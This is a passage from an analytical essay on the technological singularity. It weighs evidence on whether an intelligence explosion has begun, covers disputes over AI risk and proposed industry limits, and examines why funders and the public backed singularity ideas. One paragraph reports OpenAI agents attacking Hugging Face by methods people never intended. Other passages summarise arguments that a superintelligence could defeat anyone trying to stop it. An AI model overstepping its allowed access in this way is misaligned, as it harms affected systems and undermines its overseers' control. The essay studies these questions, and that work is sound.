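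The French computer scientist Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk with a different objection in a post reproduced in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). He wrote that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, even though Musk has billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot can do the things an eight-year-old can do without practice. Other users replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers.

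LeCun has a good case against Musk's word "unequivocal". Most definitions of superintelligence require a machine to beat people at nearly everything, and Good's required it to surpass them in all intellectual activities. LeCun's objection is weaker against an intelligence explosion. Chalmers had shown that an explosion needs only some ability that improves itself and is linked to other abilities, and a machine that cannot drive might still be very good at designing machines.

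### Whether it has begun

If the singularity means accelerating change, it has begun, but by Kurzweil's account it began billions of years ago. The Collisons' date of 1 January 2026 marks a jump in their company's figures. It would take several more years to tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a faster trend.

In Vinge's sense of the word, people should be losing the ability to foresee what comes next. The executives act as if they still have it, publishing forecasts for 2027 and 2030 and planning enormous investments around them. The Riemann proof comes closest to an exception. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that nobody yet fully understands it. Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, but he said that Claude often outpaced him, and its advances went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. People can be sure the result is correct without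 being able to follow it. But they did choose the problem. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) argues that science has crossed a threshold, but also that human researchers still set the agenda, suggest the first strategies and have to make sense of the results.

An intelligence explosion is the easiest of the three to test, because it requires AI to speed up AI research by a growing amount. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI. A doubling would mean that researchers achieve in one year with AI what would take them two without it. The same month, Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining.

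A loop can speed up research a great deal without sustaining itself. Suppose a new model makes research 10 per cent faster, the resulting improvements add another 8 per cent, and each later gain is also four-fifths of the one before. The gains will level off at a total of 50 per cent. If each gain were larger than the one before, the total would grow without limit, as Good imagined. The two cases are hard to tell apart in the first few rounds because research gets faster in both.

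This may explain why people with access to much of the same evidence describe it so differently. METR had guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If research there were going 50 per cent faster, AI would account for 40 of those percentage points, a large effect but well short of a doubling. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry", the same month his company published a more cautious system card. Both can be true if recursive self-improvement has begun but is still weak.

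Those closest to the research mostly put the explosion in the future. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves without human help, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). In November he thought AI might drive fundamental advances in training methods "as soon as 2027". Wang also wrote about self-improvement in the future tense. Together, the measurements and forecasts suggest that Good's explosion had not started by the end of 2026, though one could reasonably expect it within a few years.

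The attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence either way. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would involve an AI that sets its own goals and sustains itself. OpenAI's agents were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. But neither Good nor Vinge made independent goals part of the definition. In Bostrom's version of the paperclip example, the machine also pursues the goal people gave it, and it is dangerous because it uses methods they never intended, as the agents did.

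### The dispute over the outcome

While AI companies were taking up the word "singularity", MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, was trying to stop them from building superintelligence. In 2023 it shifted its priorities from technical research to policy and public communication. On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they argue that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone.

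Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers do not know what drives a modern AI has acquired, because they train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well rather than by writing goals into it. They compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food. People later became clever enough to invent sweeteners that taste of sugar but contain almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence might satisfy its own drives in ways just as remote from what its makers rewarded. It would have no need of people and would be able to defeat anyone who tried to stop it.

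Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Altman mainly about how many chances people will get to correct mistakes. If AI improves along a smooth curve, companies can find and fix problems in weak systems before they build strong ones. The break-in at Hugging Face was a lesson of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that engineers learn these lessons on systems they can still switch off, but must then apply them to one that nobody can switch off, where the methods have to work the first time. They are right that this step must come if AI keeps improving. They are much less convincing when they claim near-certainty about what would happen after it, because nobody knows how far such a system's goals would be from human ones, or whether a small difference would be fatal.

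They want an international treaty to halt the work. It would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without monitoring. In 2000 Yudkowsky opposed bans on technology and wanted a superintelligence as fast as possible.

People inside the companies also questioned whether the outcome would be good. Employees published a letter in July 2026, and on 12 September Amodei called for a slower pace in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Altman and Musk had both said that summer that the singularity was already here. Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted that Amodei was right.

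On 22 November, the day of Musk's post and Wang's warning, Pachocki published an essay proposing that companies agree not to train models beyond a common limit until they can better understand and monitor the models. The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* reports that he wanted to base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

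A numerical limit is easier to check than a promise to be careful. But companies cut text into pieces in different ways, so they would first have to agree on a common test. Later training can also make a model much better at a task without improving its general prediction of text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something dangerous. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave neither a value for the first limit nor a date.

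Wang's post drew more public attention, with over 8 million views in half a day. He wrote that people could hardly keep control of AI that improves itself without constraint, and he criticised colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable and ask only how to build it safely. This broke with Vinge and Kurzweil, who had both thought that nobody could stop superintelligence. When readers reacted with alarm, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model for months.

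Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out in Common Dreams that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. The article also reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until federal safety rules exist. The conservative broadcaster Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings people needed. The day before Wang's post, protesters in London had held a March Against AI Extinction.

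Some critics of the companies do not think superintelligence is the danger. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that it is not coming, and that the risk comes from the people who control the technology. Governments and companies can already use AI for surveillance and automated warfare, and a singularity that goes well for its owners could still be bad for everyone else. Kurzweil never dealt with this when he promised a benign outcome, because he assumed that cheap technology would spread.

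Fithian wanted the companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and the United States to negotiate an international agreement with China. Supporters of the race argue, as Vinge did in 1993, that a country that stops will lose to one that continues. An agreement binding both countries would remove that reason to race, but only if each could check that the other was not secretly training a more powerful model.

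## Why funders and the public paid attention

Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute found their first important backers while AI was progressing slowly. In 2009, when leading researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing, Google was helping to open Singularity University, Thiel had already supported the institute for more than three years, and national magazines were writing about Kurzweil. Writers have explained this by religion, fear of death, commercial interest, ideology or the strength of the arguments. Each explanation predicts different supporters, but more than one can be true, because an editor, a company and a rich donor may have had different reasons.

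### A date, a chart and a promise

Much of the public learned about the singularity from magazines and films. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Geraci (2010) lists favourable coverage in the New York Times and a Rolling Stone profile of Kurzweil, which the Chicago Tribune promptly quoted. He also reports that in 2009 the Tribeca film festival in New York chose *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about Kurzweil, as one of 24 films from more than 2,200 entries, and that advance tickets ran out before sales to the general public began. In 2010 the New York Times ran a long feature on Kurzweil in its Sunday business section, and in February 2011 Time printed the headline "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal" on its cover.

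Time's headline gave a date and a promise that affected readers personally. A 40-year-old reader would be 74 in 2045 and might live to see it. The AAAI panel had published no dates, and Chalmers had argued only for superintelligence within centuries, so neither gave editors such a headline. The institute's message also affected readers personally, since a badly designed AI might kill them, but by then the institute no longer named a year.

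Kurzweil also had charts, whose rising lines were easy to print and understand. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan (2025) recalls debating him at the 2008 Summit, where Kurzweil showed slides of accelerating technologies. Horgan answered with problems on which science had made little progress, such as cancer, schizophrenia and how brains produce minds, but unsolved problems are harder to show in a striking graph. The historical part of Kurzweil's computing chart was correct, so a journalist could easily miss where the extrapolation began.

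Kurzweil's personal story attracted interest. The Times reported that he meant to live for hundreds of years and bring back the dead, including his father. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's critical book *More Everything Forever* (2025), describes the 50 boxes of letters, music and bills that Kurzweil keeps for this purpose. He also had famous admirers. Bill Gates recommended his books and once said that nobody was better at predicting the future of AI. The investor Steve Jurvetson called Kurzweil's extension of Moore's law "the most important thing ever graphed". The lawyer Alan Dershowitz and the motivational speaker Tony Robbins appear in Kurzweil's film of *The Singularity Is Near*.

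Such endorsements matter because, as Fisher and Severini point out, most people know little about how AI works and take their cues from prominent figures, metaphors and "folk theories". In *Singularity Schtick*, his Scientific American reply to the Times feature, Horgan objected that the newspaper treated the belief of clever, successful people as a reason to take the singularity seriously. He wrote that he knew clever, successful Catholics and Buddhists, and that their faith did not make resurrection or reincarnation any more credible. Gates later endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book mostly about how things could go wrong, so his support is not evidence for the hopeful version in particular.

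Hostile articles also spread the idea. Horgan repeated the promise of immortality to mock it. HuffPost UK's *A Singular Sort of Cult* compares the movement to eugenics, but also quotes a long passage from Yudkowsky's *Principles* about endless growth for every human being and names the companies and millionaires funding the movement. According to Geraci, something similar happened in Britain in 2007, after a report for the government took the possibility of intelligent machines seriously. Some scientists dismissed the report as uninformed, but it prompted them to hold a public discussion.

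Geraci makes the same point about novels. Charles Stross imagined machines that use uploaded human minds as money, and Cory Doctorow built a murder mystery around mind uploading at Disneyland. Neither presented the future as a paradise, but their readers got used to its technology. All this shows that editors, publishers and festivals expected an audience, but it doesn't show how many people came to believe in a singularity, and Geraci gives no figures.

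### Religion

Geraci's own explanation is religious. In ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as the Book of Revelation, good people suffer in a corrupt world, but God will soon replace it, as he has always planned, and they will live for ever in glorified bodies. In the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, people suffer because their bodies make them learn slowly, forget and die, but evolution will soon and inevitably free them. Their minds will live for ever in machines, and computers will bring back the dead by simulating them. Geraci calls this pattern "Apocalyptic AI". He argues that its authors mostly reject the God of the Bible but borrow authority from the biblical story of salvation.

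The parallel is close, and Kurzweil invited it by calling his work a "spiritual quest". But a likeness between texts does not by itself explain why people read them or paid for them. Geraci also surveyed robotics enthusiasts, whom he reached through the website robots.net and elsewhere, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind. That is a large share for a hobby that has little to do with immortality. However, people can read such a book without believing it, and those who had read one were probably more willing to answer questions about it.

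Geraci's evidence from professionals is mixed. He quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who complained that singularity books were as common in computer science departments as pictures of the Rapture in evangelical bookshops. But when Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims.

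Japan offers a better test of whether the appetite for Apocalyptic AI comes from Judaeo-Christian tradition. If it does, people in a country without that tradition should tell different stories about robots, and Geraci finds that they do. In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, spiritual power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rivers. Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature within them. Japanese writers like Mori welcomed robots into ordinary life and did not expect to escape their bodies by moving their minds into machines.

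This fits the theory, but Geraci compared American futurists with Japanese engineers, and futurists and engineers would probably differ even within one country. He did not survey Japanese readers. The later founding of the Japan Society of Singularity Studies also shows that people can take up the idea without a Christian or Jewish background, though the group is small.

Geraci cites Amarnath Amarasingam, who argued in 2008 that futurology is a new religious movement with charismatic leaders, authoritative texts and a notion of salvation. Amarasingam used rational choice theory, which treats religions as competitors in a market and believers as customers who weigh what a religion demands against what it offers. Rather than trying to refute the futurologists, he assumed that their predictions would come true and asked how traditional religions would then fare. He concluded that they would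 face a serious rival. This is a reasonable way to think about a world in which the technology works, but it does much less to explain why anyone gave money beforehand, because a religion that demonstrably cured ageing would attract people for the same reason as an effective medicine.

The religious explanation also does little to distinguish Kurzweil from his critics within the movement. CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2017), an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, defines technological millenarianism as the belief that new technology will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. By this definition Kurzweil and Yudkowsky are both millenarians. If an apocalyptic message were enough to attract the public, Yudkowsky's should have done as well as Kurzweil's, but magazines preferred Kurzweil's, which promised a good outcome.

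The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, accepts that the singularity resembles religion but explains the resemblance differently. His *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* describes a wish to transform human life that is common to many cultures. Before the Enlightenment, people could express it only through religion, magical medicine and spiritual practices. Afterwards they could also use science. On this account, the singularity and religion respond to the same wish, and their resemblance does not count against the forecast. Religions promised that the blind would see long before surgeons could remove cataracts. Whether a machine can extend life depends on medicine and engineering, not on how closely the forecast resembles the Book of Revelation.

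### Not wanting to die

A simpler explanation is that people want to live longer, as Kurzweil certainly does. His father, a conductor, died of a heart attack at 57, when Kurzweil was 22, and Kurzweil traces his interest in future technology to that loss. By 2024 he had fed his father's writings into a language model and was asking it questions. When he asked this "Dad Bot" "What's the meaning of life?", it replied "Love". Becker thinks the answers look like those of any chatbot, and he reads much of Kurzweil's work as an attempt to build a world in which nobody's father dies.

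Thiel and Tallinn were both in their late thirties when they started giving to the institute, and Google's founders were 35 when Larry Page spoke at the founding meeting of Singularity University. Their ages might suggest that fear of death did not also motivate the donors, but age is an imperfect test because young people fear death too, and Kurzweil's dates gave them a better chance of living to see the singularity. A donor who was 38 in 2005 would be 78 in 2045, the year Kurzweil predicted for it, while Kurzweil would be 97.

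Donors who want longer lives can also pay for medical research directly. Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* reports that Altman put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, a company trying to rejuvenate human bodies. That is more than thirty times the institute's total income from 2010 to 2013. Altman also signed up with a company that aims to preserve customers' brains for later uploading. He is clearly serious about living longer, though Retro Biosciences is a business and might also make him money.

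Fear of death explains the demand for Kurzweil's health books, and part of the appeal of Time's cover, better than it explains gifts to the institute. People who badly want to live have as much reason to fund protection against a dangerous AI as a cure for ageing, so a donor's fear of death is not enough to predict which organisation will get the money.

### A forecast that raises money

Sociologists who study technological expectations hold that a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. A confident promise attracts investors, and their money gives engineers a target. Competitors see the investment and join in because they risk falling behind if the technology works. Together they produce some of the progress the forecast described, which makes the forecaster more credible.

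Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who calculated that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. He calls Moore's law a decision, because chip industry executives planned for the next doubling and chose to pay for it. Kurzweil had presented the same trend as one case of a law that applies to all of evolution. His version suited people who sell technology, because customers who believe that growth is inevitable only have to ask how to prepare for it. Becker adds that talk of inevitability relieves inventors of blame for the consequences.

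Singularity University fits well with a commercial explanation of the attention, in which the money comes from companies that gain something and the message is about business. Its teachers used Kurzweil's books, and Diamandis promised executives the "forward looking radar" to see how technology would change their industries within five to ten years. Geraci reports that the classes also attracted advisers to the Israeli president, Shimon Peres, and the Canadian prime minister. They presumably wanted policy guidance, which a forecast with dates appears to offer.

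Kurzweil also argued for public money. He testified to Congress in favor of a law on nanotechnology research, telling members that "we're not staying with the limitations of biology". The law passed in December 2003. In 2007 a report by Congress's Joint Economic Committee cited him and discussed the singularity. Geraci writes that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology. But scientists and companies wanted the money too, and Geraci does not try to separate Kurzweil's influence from theirs. The final law also included concerns about cyborgs and extremely intelligent machines, so members had noticed the dangers as well as the promise.

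Kurzweil probably believed his own forecasts, even though he made money from them. In 2010 Horgan wondered in Scientific American whether Kurzweil still believed them or was only repeating them to sell books, lectures, consulting, food supplements, courses and films. The suspicion was natural, but Kurzweil had kept to his main dates for years and had been thinking about how to bring back the dead since soon after college. By 2025 Horgan himself was writing about Kurzweil's yearning for immortality as something real.

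People also use the commercial explanation against warnings about AI. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who claims that some chief executives issue warnings because regulation would protect their companies from new competitors. Any public statement about AI can help somebody's business, so such a benefit is weak evidence about motive. The sponsors of Singularity University plausibly expected some commercial benefit. Gifts to the institute are harder to explain this way, because it had nothing to sell its donors except tickets to the Summit.

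### The TESCREAL thesis

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru attribute the funding to ideology. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists hope people will merge with technology and spread through space. Rationalists, who formed a community around Yudkowsky's website Less Wrong, try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists think the far future is among the most important concerns in ethics.

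Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres, who studied the writings of prominent figures, press investigations into the money that connects the organisations, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They concluded that the seven movements have common roots and overlapping members, and expect either utopia or apocalypse. They also concluded that the movements share the eugenicists' preoccupation with intelligence and some of their prejudices, and that very rich supporters give them great influence. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, has a page also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which presents the paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI.

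Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google are after profit, but considers the ideology just as important. If that is right, believers should have backed AGI before ordinary investors saw a profit in it. Thiel and Tallinn did this at DeepMind, investing before it had a product. Torres's thesis is therefore strongest for the years around 2010. The ideology is less necessary to explain later investment, because by then companies had products to sell.

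The movement's historical connection with eugenics is weak evidence of why people gave it money. Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, but a donor to the institute in 2006 may not have known or cared about this. Torres also points out that Bostrom listed as a risk to humanity the possibility that less "intellectually talented" people would have more children. That is better evidence because it shows such ideas in the work of one of the movement's leading thinkers, but it does not show that anybody gave money because of them.

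Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label "TESCREAL" has a use. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he thinks it will kill everyone. Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for the deaths of the sick and hungry people it could have saved. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely decide the future, and that intelligent beings descended from humanity can and should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything, but whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech.

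Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Torres counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements as a TESCREAList, so this person would qualify if she also cared about the far future. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* similarly objects that the label lets critics attribute the worst views of anyone in the group to everyone in it.

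Torres also calls the bundle a secular religion, invented by atheists who missed the hope and purpose that traditional religion provides. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for purpose in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and sees nothing sinister in that.

Gebru and Torres answer the charge that they group opponents together. They acknowledge that people can work on AGI without sharing these views, and they treat utopia and apocalypse as parts of the same outlook, since many who warn of extinction still want AGI if it can be made safe. This describes Altman and Musk well. The theory also explains why certain rich people thought AI was worth their attention, but not what they thought should be done about it. Because it puts Andreessen and Yudkowsky in the same group, it cannot explain why a donor would support one and not the other.

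Becker attributes the appeal to a more specific fantasy, that people who understand computers could solve every problem. He finds an early version in Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950). In the story, machines too complicated for anyone to check run the world's economy and quietly remove their opponents from positions of influence without physically harming anyone. The machines are benevolent and never wrong, so nobody needs politics. Becker argues that the singularity holds the same promise, with programming as the most important activity in the universe.

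His theory predicts that the idea should appeal most to people who made their fortunes in software and the internet, and nearly all of the best-known backers made theirs that way. Becker persuaded Horgan, who now sees the movement as a mutant form of "tech-fueled capitalism" whose leaders want more life and territory as well as more money. But people in software had also watched computers improve for decades, and some had enough money to act on their conclusions.

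### The arguments themselves

The backers may simply have found the arguments convincing. Becker asked Chalmers about the premises, and Chalmers replied that claims of exponential growth are "quite common" in the technology world. Someone who had worked through twenty years of Moore's law would find Kurzweil's chart less strange than a historian or biologist might.

If people paid attention because of the arguments, the arguments should have persuaded those who looked for mistakes in them, and interest should have grown as the evidence improved. Tallinn is the best example of someone who looked for mistakes, since he searched for a good rebuttal before he gave anything. As for the evidence, Selman recalled that many AI researchers changed their minds once machine perception started to work. Horgan treated the singularity as a joke in 2008 but had come to take it seriously by 2025, partly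 because ChatGPT surprised him. The evidence changed his mind about how important AI was, but not about how good the outcome would be. He still rejects the forecast of immortality and thinks science has made no breakthrough against cancer or mental illness since 2008.

Kurzweil's argument was persuasive but had a serious flaw. He claimed that when one technology reaches its limit, another takes over and the overall trend continues. Becker gives a counterexample from transport. For thousands of years people could travel no faster than a horse, at about 35 miles an hour. Trains passed that speed in the 1830s, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets then kept raising the record until the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles an hour on 26 May 1969. Nobody had gone faster by the time Becker's book came out in 2025.

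The speed record for human travel doubled about every 15 years between 1830 and 1969. An investor who extended that curve would have expected people to travel at around 350,000 miles an hour by 2025. Like Kurzweil's chart of computers, the curve covered more than a century and several technologies. Each new vehicle had arrived in time to continue it, but nobody found a cheap successor to the rocket. Kurzweil's computing curve has lasted longer than its critics expected, but someone who saw both charts in the middle of their rise could not have told which would continue.

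The quality of the arguments also can't explain the timing of the press coverage. When Time announced in 2011 that people would become immortal, gains in life expectancy were slowing in Europe and AI's recent successes had barely begun. Nothing since 2005 had made Kurzweil's dates more credible. But he had since gained a university, two films and a growing number of earlier articles for journalists to quote.

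### Who paid for hope and who paid for caution

The promise of a benign outcome should matter most to people who supported the hopeful organisations, and least to those who supported the cautionary ones. The table compares some of the known backers, based mostly on reports in HuffPost UK and Truthdig. HuffPost UK also lists NASA as a sponsor of Singularity University, but NASA was the university's landlord.

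| Organisation | Outlook | Known backers |
|---|---|---|
| Singularity University | Technology will solve humanity's great problems | Google, Nokia, Autodesk, Genentech, ePlanet Capital, the Kauffman Foundation |
| Singularity Institute | AI is dangerous unless its goals are right | Thiel, Tallinn |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | New technology might destroy humanity | Tallinn, a co-founder |
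| Future of Life Institute | Advanced AI needs strict precautions | Tallinn, a co-founder, and Vitalik Buterin |

The hopeful organisation got its support largely from companies, and the cautionary ones got theirs largely from individuals. A company can easily justify sponsoring lectures on how technology will cure disease and create new markets, but would find it much harder to explain to shareholders why it was supporting people who think its products might kill everyone. Kurzweil's optimism therefore made corporate sponsorship possible, although the sponsors also wanted contacts and publicity and might have supported any fashionable course on new technology.

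The framing does not explain the cautionary donors well. Tallinn gave to the Singularity Institute and then helped found two more organisations concerned with catastrophe. Buterin, who made his money in cryptocurrency, provided most of the funds for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called on laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. If Tallinn and Buterin had expected ordinary progress to lead to a good outcome, as Kurzweil did, they would have had no reason to fund these organisations.

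Torres would reply that such donors want to prevent extinction because they hope for a magnificent future among the stars. That may be true of some of them, but they expect that future to require a great deal of deliberate work on safety, whereas Kurzweil's version was benign because it required none. A donor can also want to prevent extinction simply because he and his children would die in it.

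Thiel's motives are the hardest to determine. He admired Kurzweil, gave to the institute and invested in DeepMind, so his record fits almost every explanation. He may have had several motives at once.

The known amounts are too incomplete for a firm comparison. Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's claim that a group of current and former billionaires has put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL bundle, but that total covers both Andreessen and Tallinn, so it mixes money for speeding AI up with money for making it safe. In the early years the hopeful side could attract larger sums. Singularity University had a Google grant, which it later lost, worth $1.5 million a year, more than the institute's income in 2010 or 2011.

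Kurzweil may still have helped the institute indirectly. Some of his readers surely found it by searching for "singularity", as Yudkowsky had predicted, and the Summit relied on his name to attract attendees. But when the institute and its supporters traced where donors and researchers had come from, they mostly named Less Wrong, the fellowship programme and a Harry Potter story. Nobody seems to have counted how many had first become interested through Kurzweil.
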